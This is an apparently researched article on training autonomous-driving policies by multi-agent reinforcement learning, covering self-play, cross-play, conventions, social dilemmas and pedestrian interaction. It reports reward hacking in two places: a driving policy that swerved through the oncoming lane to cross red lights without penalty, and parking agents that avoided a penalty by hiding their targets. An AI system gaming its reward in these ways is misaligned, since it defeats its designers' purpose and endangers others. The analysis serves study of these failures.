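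The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths, so none waited for a car to stop or stepped back when it didn't. *SHRED* replaces them with learned pedestrians that can react, and doubles a vehicle's collision penalty when it hits a pedestrian. Even so, it lists among its limitations that right-of-way conventions and traffic rules may not emerge if the rewards don't include them.

### A low score with few collisions

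Sisask and colleagues also tested both networks in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator with its own scripted traffic. The networks received the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines the driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction: 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs two red lights and one stop sign scores 100 × 0.7² × 0.8, or about 39.

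The table gives the results on the Leaderboard's test routes. Infractions are per kilometre.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Average infraction factor | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Red-light violations | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
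| Times blocked | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The Transformer scored 64 points lower than Gigaflow, although it hit other vehicles no more often. Most of the points it lost were for violating traffic signs and lights. At its average violation rates, the penalties for one kilometre of driving multiply the score by 0.7^2.20 × 0.8^0.73, or 0.39, even with no collisions.

Many of the stop-sign violations were harmless. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% of them, the junction was empty or the policy did not need to interact with the other cars there. In another 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

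They also examined 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. In about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction, but the training reward penalised only contact with a red line.

The other 16% were cases of reward hacking, in which a policy earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The simulated stop line covers only the lane entering the junction, so the policy had learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive round the line and cross on red without a penalty. Gigaflow had almost no red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues believe Gigaflow modelled lights in much the same way, and they cannot explain the difference.

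### Which failures need a second driver?

Many of these failures could occur with no other driver present. The table also draws on 56 failed runs in which the policy drove one car among scripted IDM cars in Waymax, a simulator that replays Waymo's recorded scenes.

| Failure | Frequency | Could one car show it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the road edge with its side or its rear end | 32% of Waymax failures | Yes |
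| Stops halfway through a tight turn | Some of the 17% of CARLA runs that ended blocked | Yes |
| Runs a stop sign with nobody to yield to | 62% of stop-sign violations | Yes |
| Is caught by a light that changes after it crosses the line | 84% of red-light violations | Yes |
| Drives round a red line through the oncoming lane | 16% of red-light violations | Yes, though it endangers others |
| Leaves too little room when passing | 13% of Waymax failures | Yes, if the other vehicle is parked |
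| Turns off its route when stopped vehicles block the way | Some of the 45% of CARLA runs that left the route | Yes, if those vehicles are parked |
| Hits a vehicle that brakes ahead of it or to its side | 14% of Waymax failures | No |
| Moves into another vehicle's lane and is hit | 11% of Waymax failures | No |
| Fails to yield at a stop sign and creates danger | 14% of stop-sign violations | No |
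| Pulls out to pass and meets an oncoming car that also stops | Some of the 17% of CARLA runs that ended blocked | No |

The failures in the last four rows require another moving vehicle whose path conflicts with the tested car's. Only the standoff requires that vehicle to react, so the other three could also happen with a replayed car.

In a standoff, the tested car moves into the oncoming lane to pass a vehicle, and both it and the approaching car brake before they touch. Each then blocks the other, and neither backs up or pulls aside. CARLA ends the run after 180 seconds without action. The Transformer observes only the present scene, so as long as nothing moves, it gets no new information that could change its choice. Memory alone does not seem to solve the problem, since Deep Sets has memory and was blocked four times as often. But the networks also differ in other ways, and the counts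 include cars that stopped in tight turns.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Gigaflow, attributes 33% of the Gigaflow policy's infractions in CARLA to similar gridlocks caused by the simulator's scripted traffic. A scripted car that will not reverse can hold up a junction, but a human driver would still have to find a way past it, so a policy that cannot do so has a weakness of its own.

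Of the 15 vehicle collisions that the Transformer had in CARLA, five were side-swipes, three happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane, and two followed a failure to yield at a four-way stop. In three others a scripted car hit it from behind, and in one a scripted car drove head-on into its lane. In the remaining case, the cars were already touching when the run began.

### How self-play hides reliance on other drivers

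Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Tests in which one policy drives every car are unlikely to reveal this, because the car that pulls out and the car that has to brake for it learned their responses together.

Suppose a policy pulls out in front of another car in 20% of encounters and avoids a collision only if that car brakes. If copies of the policy brake in time in 99.9% of these cases, 0.02% of encounters end in a collision. If other drivers brake in time in only 95% of cases, the collision rate is 1%, which is 50 times as high, even though the policy pulls out just as often. Counting collisions among copies therefore doesn't show whether a policy seldom pulls out or often does so and avoids a collision because the other car brakes.

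The 63 staged crossings cannot show how the policy would respond to a human driver, because the same network drove both cars. Both were set to be as cautious as possible, and in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. A human on the main road would usually expect to go first. The policy on the side road might brake in response, or it might keep going.

The random collision weights should reduce this reliance. About one car in ten has a weight below 0.1, and the others cannot tell which one it is, so counting on every driver to brake is risky. Sisask and colleagues recorded collisions during the last tenth of the Transformer's training, and in 49% of them, one of the cars had a weight below 0.1. In 8%, both drivers were this careless, although such pairs made up only 1% of all pairs.

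If the 49% includes the 8% and the weights are spread evenly, the share of collisions and the risk for each kind of pair are as follows.

| Cars with a weight below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Risk relative to the average pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 8 |

A pair with one careless driver is thus about 3.6 times as likely to collide as a pair with none, and a pair with two is about 13 times as likely. Since 3.6² is also about 13, the figures fit a simple model in which a crash happens only if both drivers fail to prevent it, and a careless driver fails 3.6 times as often as a careful one. In that model, a careful driver still prevents many crashes, but its chance of being hit depends on the other driver too. Sisask and colleagues likewise suggest that avoiding collisions is a joint effort and that there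 is a limit to what one driver can do.

Staying on the road depends much less on other cars. Cars with a low penalty weight for leaving the road left it more often, but all cars with a weight above 0.25 stayed on it about equally well.

The collision figures probably overstate how dangerous each careless driver is. A collision ends the run only for cars with a weight of at least 0.5, so a careless car can keep driving and crash again. The figures also don't explain about half of all collisions, in which neither driver had a weight below 0.1.

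### Which explanations have been tested?

Sisask and colleagues suggest that their policies did worse than Gigaflow because of smaller scale, a less complete reward and unfamiliar maps. They did not test any of these explanations by changing one factor and repeating the full training run.

Their evidence on scale is mixed. Gigaflow's network has about 6 million parameters, ten times as many as either of their networks, but larger networks were hardly more capable in their own preliminary experiments. Gigaflow also trained on 9,500 years of driving, which may matter more. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it at several stages of training on a highway where an obstruction forced every lane to merge into one. After about 95 years of training, cars in the far lane merged only sometimes. After about 950 years, all of them did. The Transformer trained for only 57 years, so longer training could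 plausibly improve its merging and passing.

More training is less likely to teach a policy to obey a sign that doesn't affect its reward, and it may not stop the policy from relying on other drivers either. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports at-fault collisions for policies trained by self-play for up to 100 billion steps, driving both among copies of themselves and among IDM cars. The gap in collisions between the two kinds of traffic did not close with more training, and it was wider under the more complex of the two rewards.

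The reward is the most likely explanation for the results at stop signs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list penalties for running red lights and stop signs among Gigaflow's reward terms, although Sisask and colleagues find the Gigaflow paper inconsistent about this. If Gigaflow was penalized for running stop signs, its clean record at them shows that a policy can learn a rule it is penalized for breaking, but is no evidence that the rule emerges without a penalty. The test with hidden stop lines supports this explanation but does not settle it, because none of the policies tested was trained with a penalty. The loophole at red lights clearly comes from how the reward defines a violation, but this does not explain why Gigaflow did well under a similar definition.

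Differences between the maps may explain some of the trouble with tight turns, but not all of it. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies first encountered such roads in the test. Neither system had trained on the maps in Waymax, yet the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes there, against 0.43% for Gigaflow.

Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. Yielding is harder to reward, because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line. They suggest adding human driving data. Cornelisse and colleagues did this because pure self-play can produce conventions that work among the cars but are incompatible with human drivers.

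## What happens when drivers from separate training runs meet?

Two training runs can use the same simulator, reward and algorithm and still produce policies whose cars crash into each other. Each run starts from different random parameters and collects different driving data, so it can arrive at its own driving convention. Cars that run copies of one policy share its convention, but cars from another run may not.

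*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that must cooperate with partners they have never practiced with, a problem known as zero-shot coordination. The designers may agree on a learning algorithm beforehand, but not on what the agents should do. One of the paper's examples is autonomous vehicles from several firms, which have to deal with each other in new situations every day.

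### The cross-play matrix

To test for this problem, researchers train the same algorithm several times with different random seeds, which are the numbers that start the random generator. They then pair every policy with every other and enter the results in a cross-play matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the score when policy i meets policy j. The diagonal shows how each policy does with its own copies. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, summarise a matrix of n policies like this:

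```
self-play average   =  mean of the n diagonal entries
cross-play average  =  mean of the n(n − 1) other entries
gap                 =  self-play average − cross-play average
```

Suppose two cars meet head-on in a street with no markings that is wide enough for both. In run A the cars learned to steer to their own left, and in run B to their own right. Cars that follow different rules steer into the same half of the street. The collision rates are then:

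| | Partner from run A | Partner from run B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car from run A** | 0% | 100% |
| **Car from run B** | 100% | 0% |

A developer who tests each policy only with its own copies sees the two zeros.

A larger matrix can still miss the problem by chance. If each run is equally likely to learn to keep left or right, five runs all agree one time in 16. If nine runs in ten learn to keep right, there is a 59% chance that all five do and the rarer convention is missing from the test.

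The average can also mislead. If three runs keep left and two keep right, 12 of the 20 entries off the diagonal are 100% and the other eight are 0%, so the average is 60% even though no pair is near that figure. Wolski and colleagues likewise found that cross-play scores tend to form clusters. They also warn that a few weak policies can distort the average, because each takes part in many pairings. With five runs, one bad run affects eight of those 20 entries.

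### Why the reward favours neither side

Let J(A, B) be the average reward when policies A and B meet. Let A′ and B′ be their mirror images, which steer left wherever the originals steer right. If the street and the starting positions are symmetric, reflecting the whole scene changes nothing that affects the reward:

```
J(A, B)  =  J(A′, B′)
```

Two cars that keep left get the same score as two that keep right. Raising the crash penalty doesn't make separate runs more likely to choose the same side, because it lowers only the score of mismatched pairs, and these disappear from self-play once a run has settled on one side.

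Small accidents early in training decide which side that is. Suppose a safe pass is worth 1 and a crash −10, and the cars in a run currently steer left with probability p:

```
steering left   =  p − 10·(1 − p)  =  11p − 10
steering right  =  (1 − p) − 10·p  =  1 − 11p
```

Steering left earns more than steering right when p is above one half. At p = 0.51, steering left earns −4.39 and steering right earns −4.61, so the next update raises p, which makes the difference larger. In the crossing game, by contrast, training pushes a shared network towards a mixture.

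*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) reports this kind of split in a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, and at each step each agent chose a direction to move or stood still. Each saw only its nearby surroundings and the direction of its own goal. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and then received a new goal. It lost 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Lerer and Peysakhovich, like Tang, phased in the collision penalty; they did so over the first half of training.

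Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 20 separate groups of agents in a driving game, and some groups learned to drive on the left while others learned to drive on the right. When they moved one agent into a group of nine that used the other side, it earned less reward than it had in its own group. The game doesn't model steering angles or braking distances, but the result shows that identical training can produce incompatible traffic rules.

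More realistic simulators often remove this tie. A reward for staying in the proper lane favours one side directly, and goals taken from recordings usually lie on the legal side of the road. Policies from separate runs could still differ on matters that the map and goals don't settle, such as who pulls in first on a narrow street.

### Nocturne's mixed traffic

Vinitsky and colleagues checked for such disagreements in Nocturne. They trained their best policy five times with different seeds, then used the policy from one seed to control half the cars in each scene and the policy from another to control the rest. They tested every pair on the same 100 scenes and found no sign of incompatibility in goal rates or collision rates.

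This is weak evidence that the runs shared conventions, because the policies often collided even with their own copies. A policy that ignored other cars would do equally badly with every partner, so its matrix would show no gap. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that incompatible conventions may appear only once policies become more capable.

The design also dilutes any effect. In a scene with eight controlled cars, four from each seed, a car has seven possible partners and four of them come from the other seed. Suppose that only the quarter of cars with crossing paths had a close encounter, and that meeting a car from the other seed raised their chance of a crash by ten percentage points. The overall collision rate would rise by

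```
0.25 × 4/7 × 10  =  1.4 points
```

With about 850 cars in 100 scenes, the standard error of one entry in the matrix is also about 1.4 points. Using the same scenes for every pair and averaging over all pairs both reduce the noise, but a moderate effect would still be hard to see. Moving one car into a group from another run, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did, is a more sensitive test because that car then meets only cars from the other run.

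### A test with better drivers

Few driving studies since then seem to report cross-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* reports it for policies that reach most of their goals. Each policy first learned to imitate human drivers in one city, then trained by self-play on the map of a second city, with a penalty for departing too far from the imitation policy. The researchers repeated the self-play stage with five seeds and tested all 25 pairings. The table gives results for the policy version with the highest success rate for each pair of cities.

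| First city → second city | Success with own copies | Success with other seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Boston → Singapore | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Singapore → Boston | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Singapore → Pittsburgh | 86.2% | 85.8% |

The study reports 48 such comparisons, taken at different points in training. The largest drop in success was half a percentage point. Poor driving overall can't easily explain the lack of a gap here, as it could in Nocturne.

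A more likely reason, and the one the paper gives, is that the policies from all the runs stayed close to human driving, which left little room for them to develop their own conventions. However, the cross-play matrices cover only these anchored policies. The same study trained other policies from scratch by self-play, and these reached about 99% of their goals among copies of themselves but drove less like humans. Running cross-play on those policies would test the explanation.

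The success rate also does not account for collisions on the way to the goal. Collisions do lower the study's realism score, which hardly changed in cross-play either, but that score combines them with many other features of the driving.

Cross-play can only reveal habits that differ between runs. If every run learns to pull out and rely on other cars to brake, the policies will do well in cross-play but may still be unsafe among people. The log-replay results suggest that the policies shared such a habit. Success fell when the surrounding cars followed their recordings, and the paper suggests that some merges depended on other cars responding. Sisask and colleagues found a similar reliance on other drivers in Tartu.

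Changing the seed is also a modest change, whereas two manufacturers would write their own code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in Yokai, a cooperative memory game. They built 22 versions of one algorithm by varying such things as the network type and the learning rate schedule, trained each with eight seeds, and discarded 11 versions that played badly even with their own copies. Among the rest, policies averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so pairing policies from different seeds was a good substitute for pairing different versions. The result may not carry over to driving, partly because the algorithm, other-play, is designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. Manufacturers may also choose different rewards and sensors, which the experiment did not vary.

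### Two rules for one ambulance

Hammond and colleagues report a much larger failure rate in a driving experiment, but their drivers were language models that did not learn by reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on written questions and answers about traffic rules. One copy learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described images of a simulated two-lane road in text. The two drivers then chose actions such as "move to right lane".

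In each run, an ambulance approached from behind. Hammond and colleagues counted a failure when the cars' moves conflicted and blocked its path, even without a collision. The models with opposite rules failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while two GPT-3.5 models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 62–88% and 1–17%, so chance does not explain the difference.

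Hammond and colleagues do not report how two American-trained models, or two Indian-trained ones, performed together, so some of the increase might come from fine-tuning rather than from the conflicting rules. They deliberately taught the models opposite rules, so the experiment shows that agents may stick to a convention when the other driver's is different, but not that separate training runs would develop different conventions. They describe it as a simple experiment that may not carry over to systems with complex sensors or continuous control.

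National rules may also cause less of the trouble than this experiment suggests. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities*, the imitation policy from Boston succeeded in 55.8% of cases in Boston and 42.3% in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Reflecting the Singapore map so that traffic kept right raised the success rate there only to 44.0%. The Singapore policy gained about as little from a reflected map of Boston. Most of the loss must therefore come from other differences, such as road shape and traffic density. The same policy drove all the controlled cars, so this was not a cross-play test.

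### Learning a convention from twenty observations

If a group of drivers already has a convention, a newcomer can learn it by watching them. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, adds a small amount of imitation to ordinary self-play. The designer collects a few observations of the group, each consisting of a situation and the action that a driver took in it. Training then maximises

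```
reward objective  +  λ · Σ log π(observed action | observed situation)
```

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and λ sets the weight of the imitation term.

The observations only have to favor one convention over others that earn the same reward, not teach the policy to drive. Suppose five observations show cars keeping right where they could have kept left. A policy that keeps right with probability 0.95 scores 5 × log 0.95, or −0.3, on these observations, while one that keeps right with probability 0.05 scores −15. Both policies earn the same reward, so the imitation term determines that training favors the first.

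In the traffic game, 20 observations, two per agent, were enough for training to settle on the group's side of the road. Imitation alone failed with the same data because 20 observations are far too few to learn how to reach a goal.

The method assumes that the group has a stable convention and that nobody in it would gain by deviating. It also needs a simulator whose reward is consistent with that convention. These conditions hold only partly on real roads. Human drivers differ, and some customs, such as stopping for a pedestrian who is still waiting at the roadside, may slow them down without earning reward in the simulator. The observations must also include situations where a convention matters. If one recorded moment in a thousand shows two cars negotiating a narrow street, 20 random moments will almost certainly contain none.

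A constant imitation term can even create new conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five agents that each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally, the outcome is stable only if all five choose the same option. But if the data force one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of the four would gain by switching. Reducing λ to zero during training avoids this, although a fixed λ caused no visible problems in the experiments.

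Despite these limits, the basic idea suits driving because recordings of human traffic are plentiful. Later methods that anchor self-play to human data are based on similar reasoning.

### Other-play

Other-play is for cases with no convention to observe. Hu and colleagues introduce it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but separate runs usually settle on different ones. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random get about 0.11 on average. They do much better by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both identify.

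Other-play finds such choices by training each policy with a partner that may have broken the ties differently:

```
other-play score of π  =  average over symmetries φ of  J(π, φ(π))
```

A symmetry φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that give the same reward or reflecting a symmetric street. The training program gives each agent its own random relabelling in every episode.

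In the unmarked street, φ reflects the partner half the time. A policy that always steers left then passes safely in half its encounters and crashes in the rest, for an average reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10, or −4.5. Suppose a car could also slow to a crawl and squeeze past safely whatever the other car does, for a reward of 0.5. Self-play would still train cars to pick a side, because copies that do so get a reward of 1. Other-play would train them to crawl, so cars from different runs would not crash but would all be slower than if they all steered to the same side.

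At a crossing, other-play would discourage yielding to the car on the right, because reflection turns this rule into yielding to the car on the left. It would still allow a rule that the first car to arrive goes first, since reflection does not change the order of arrival.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The symmetries were the possible ways of swapping the card colours. They trained 12 models for each method, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

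| Training method | With own copies | With other models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Models trained with the different methods score almost the same when paired with copies of themselves, but very differently when paired with other models. The prediction task, in which the network also learns to judge whether a card is playable, helped more than other-play alone.

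Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board-game club play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. An agent can therefore do well in cross-play and still be a poor partner for people, which is another reason for caution about the driving results.

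Other-play also has a theoretical gap. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that several incompatible policies can share the highest other-play score, and that the method does not choose consistently between them. For example, "the faster car goes first" and "the slower car goes first" are both unchanged by reflection, so if they earned the same reward, separate runs could learn opposite rules. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking step and prove that the result is optimal for the formal problem, but they then argue that the formal problem must be the wrong one, since zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

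Other-play's assumptions are a bigger obstacle for driving. It assumes that the agents share one reward, that the designer knows the symmetries, and that the partners were also trained by other-play. Cars have separate destinations, and most human drivers follow rules already set by law. A car trained to treat left and right as interchangeable would ignore the fact that the traffic around it keeps to one side. Other-play fits better where no public rule applies and both cars are automated, as when driverless cars from two firms meet in a car park. Hu and colleagues did not test it on driving.

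## Can each driver earn its reward while traffic gets worse?

Drivers who share a convention can still make traffic worse if each of them gains by breaking it. Suppose a car forces its way into a queue near the front, without any driver misreading another and without a crash. It saves 4 seconds, and each of the ten cars behind it loses 1 second. If a car's reward falls as its travel time rises, the car that cut in earns more, but the eleven cars together lose 6 seconds.

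Now suppose that each of the eleven cars gets one chance to push in. If k of the other cars do so, a car saves this many seconds:

```
pushing in  =  4 − k
queueing    =  −k
```

Pushing in saves a car 4 seconds whatever the others do. But if all eleven cars push in, k is 10 and each takes 6 seconds longer than if nobody had. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by an action that leaves the group worse off.

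In the crossing game, a rule about who goes first is enough to prevent a crash. In the queue, a driver gains by pushing in even when it knows exactly what everyone else will do, so preventing this requires changing what each driver gains or loses.

Self-play doesn't provide that change, because each car still earns only its own reward even though one network drives them all. The car that pushes in gets a positive advantage, while the delay lowers the rewards of the ten cars behind it.

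A reward can create this dilemma even if it has no term for speed. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. With a discount of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, a goal 20 seconds away is worth 0.134, and arriving 4 seconds sooner raises this to 0.200. If that delays ten other cars at the same distance by one second each, they lose a total of 0.128, about twice what the first car gained. Goal rates and collision rates don't show the loss, because all eleven cars still arrive safely.

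### Rewarding each car for everyone's trip

The obvious remedy is to give every car the total of all the cars' rewards. Pushing in then lowers the car's reward by 6 points instead of raising it by 4. But a shared total makes it hard to tell which car's action caused a change, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

Suppose 40 cars share a road, and each car's travel time varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. A car that earns its own reward has to detect a gain of 4 seconds against that variation. The total for 40 cars varies by √40 × 10, or 63 seconds, and the car has to detect a loss of 6. The number of trials needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect:

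```
own trip     (10 / 4)²  =    6
total        (63 / 6)²  =  110
```

Learning from the total therefore takes about 18 times as many trials.

One way round this is to run the simulation again without the car and see how much faster everyone else travels. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, use the difference, called the marginal cost, in the reward:

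```
marginal cost  =  Σ ( other car's travel time with this car  −  its travel time without this car )

reward         =  − own travel time  −  β · marginal cost
```

Most of the unrelated variation cancels out because the other cars make the same choices in both runs. In the queue, pushing in changes the reward by 4 − 10β, so it lowers the reward once β exceeds 0.4.

The cars in this study choose routes through a city, and a traffic simulator steers them. In a model of Ingolstadt where 40% of the vehicles were learned cars that minimised their own travel time, the other vehicles' trips became 1.7% longer. Adding the marginal cost to the reward reduced this increase to 1.1% and also shortened the learned cars' own trips, so selfish routing had been slowing them too. A larger β could help human drivers further but increased the learned cars' travel time and the total travel time. The simulated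 human drivers stopped adapting their routes once the learned cars were introduced, so the figures don't include any response from them.

With 400 learned cars and 10,000 simulated days, Psarou and colleagues would need four million extra simulations to use this method. They got similar results with fewer simulations by calculating the marginal cost only for the cars whose route choices most affected total travel time.

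An earlier experiment showed much larger gains but is weaker evidence about social dilemmas. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a small network with two routes. With one of their three algorithms, adding the marginal cost cut the learned cars' average trip from 62.0 to 57.7 seconds and the human drivers' from 64.4 to 51.1. But in this network the routes that selfish drivers would eventually settle on are also the best for the group. The selfish cars had not found them by the end of training, so the gain came from better learning.

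### Mixing two rewards by an angle

A designer can also give a car part of its neighbours' reward. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, borrowed a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, which expresses the mixture as an angle φ:

```
mixed reward  =  cos φ · own reward  +  sin φ · average reward of cars within 10 metres
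```

At 0° a car earns only its own reward, at 90° it earns only the neighbourhood average, and at 45° the two count equally. At −90° the car gains when its neighbourhood does badly. The paper's definition of the average includes the car itself, so at 90° a car with nobody nearby is still rewarded for its own progress.

Averaging makes the neighbours count for less than the angle suggests. If all eleven cars in the queue were within range, pushing in would change the average by (4 − 10) / 11, or −0.55. At 45° the mixed reward would still rise, by 0.71 × 4 − 0.71 × 0.55 = 2.4. The car would stop pushing in only above 82°. With the total instead of the average, the threshold would be 34°. In a real queue, a radius of 10 metres also covers only about one car in each direction, so most of the delay would not count.

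### Coordinated Policy Optimization

Finding a good angle by hand is laborious, so Peng and colleagues developed Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), which learns it. CoPO draws each new car's angle from a normal distribution initially centred on 0°. It updates the shared policy to increase the mixed reward. It then estimates how a different distribution would have changed that update, and adjusts the distribution to raise the average reward of all the cars.

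The researchers tested CoPO in five scenes in MetaDrive, a 3D simulator: a roundabout with 40 cars, an intersection without signals with 30, a tollgate with 40, a bottleneck with 20 and a parking lot with 10. A new car appeared whenever one arrived or crashed, and wrecks blocked the road for two seconds. They repeated each training run with eight seeds. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destination.

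| Training method | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Own reward, value function also sees neighbours | 64.3 | 67.7 | 81.1 | 67.4 | 54.0 |
| Own reward, number of cars raised in stages | 65.5 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 60.6 |
| CoPO | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| Angles drawn from a fixed distribution around 0° | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
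| Neighbourhood reward only | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| Average reward of all cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CoPO helped most at the intersection. Cars trained on their own reward rushed into the middle and blocked each other. CoPO's cars queued, gave way and sometimes reversed to make room, though they still cut in on each other. The mean angle rose gradually during training, at a different rate in each scene. In a separate test on a simplified roundabout, Peng and colleagues trained cars with random angles between 0° and 90°, then gave every car the same angle. The success rate was highest at an intermediate angle.

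It is less clear that CoPO worked by making cars less selfish. With angles fixed around 0°, where the neighbours' reward gets no extra weight on average, the success rate at the intersection already rose to 70.2%, about half of the full improvement. The same change made results at the tollgate much worse, so varying the angles alone isn't a general remedy. The success rate measures arrivals, not delays. As Peng and colleagues point out, yielding can also help the car that yields, because a collision ends its run. Part of the gain therefore probably came from better coordination among cars that would all have benefited from avoiding the jam.

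Peng and colleagues attribute the complete failure with the average reward of all cars to the credit assignment problem, which fits the result. The reward may also have encouraged loitering. A car received the group's average only while it remained in the scene, so it could keep earning from the others' progress by not arriving. If every car did that, there would be no progress to share, so this is also a social dilemma.

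These policies trained for one million steps, which is very few by current standards. Later policies trained on purely individual rewards do much better, though in different and often emptier scenes. The 60.5% at the intersection is therefore a poor guide to what such training can achieve now.

Peng and colleagues also replaced some of the cars with scripted ones. When 75% were scripted, the success rate at the intersection was 82% with CoPO and 54% with individual rewards. But in the parking lot, CoPO's rate fell from 65% to 39%, below the 50% for individual rewards. Cars there have to make room for each other, and CoPO's rate may have fallen because its cars made room for scripted drivers that didn't do the same.

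### Competing for a parking space

Tanner (2022), in *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning*, studied competition among up to seven learned cars in a simulated car park where about half of the spaces were already taken. Each car earned a reward for parking and lost points for crashing or taking a long time. When each car had an assigned space, seven cars parked successfully in up to 98.1% of attempts. When they chose their own spaces, the rate was 99.5%, probably because a car could take the nearest one.

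A car that chose its own space could declare it as its target, and nearby cars could see the declaration. To make cars commit to a choice, Tanner penalised them for changing or dropping a target. With larger penalties, cars drove towards a space without declaring it and committed only late. This is unsurprising, because a car lost 0.002 for each step without a target and, in the standard setting, 0.05 for dropping one. Dropping a target therefore lost a car as much reward as driving without one for 25 steps, or for 150 steps at the largest penalty tested, 0.3. Tanner considers this behaviour selfish, because other cars can't plan around a target they don't know about.

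Tanner then penalized cars for keeping a target when another car was closer to that space. Cars did not learn to give way without this penalty. The penalty made them drop their targets more often, but under the strictest version of the rule they also spent more time without a declared target. It applied only to declared targets, so a car could avoid it by heading for the same space without declaring it. Some cars counted as giving way may therefore have just stopped declaring their targets, with little effect on who got the space. Tanner counted how often cars dropped a target but did not measure how much time this saved the group.

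### Who avoids the collision when pedestrians learn too?

When road users learn together, one side can earn more reward because the other does more to avoid collisions. An early study, *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained a car together with a learning pedestrian model. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues, 2026) trained one car with twelve pedestrians on a small map with two junctions.

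The pedestrians followed computed paths, and their policy decided only whether to go or wait. Those who went sometimes jaywalked, with a probability between 0 and 25% that depended on a personal tendency the car could not observe. Training used multi-agent PPO (MAPPO). Its value function takes the whole scene as input during training, including these hidden tendencies, while each policy acts only on its own observations.

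For comparison, Aryan and colleagues trained another car alone among scripted pedestrians who never waited. They then tested each car with each kind of pedestrian for 500 episodes per pairing. An episode ended when the car reached its goal, hit a pedestrian or ran out of time. The last column is calculated from the other two rates.

| Car | Pedestrians | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
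|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | never wait | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Trained alone | learned | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Trained with pedestrians | never wait | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Trained with pedestrians | learned | 78% | 14% | 8% |

The study reports a 30% reduction in collisions, from a rate of 20% to 14%. Replacing only the pedestrians cut the rate by 4 percentage points, as did replacing only the car. Replacing both cut it by 6. On these figures, each side contributed about half of the reduction. The car became somewhat safer, and the pedestrians also took over some of the work of avoiding collisions.

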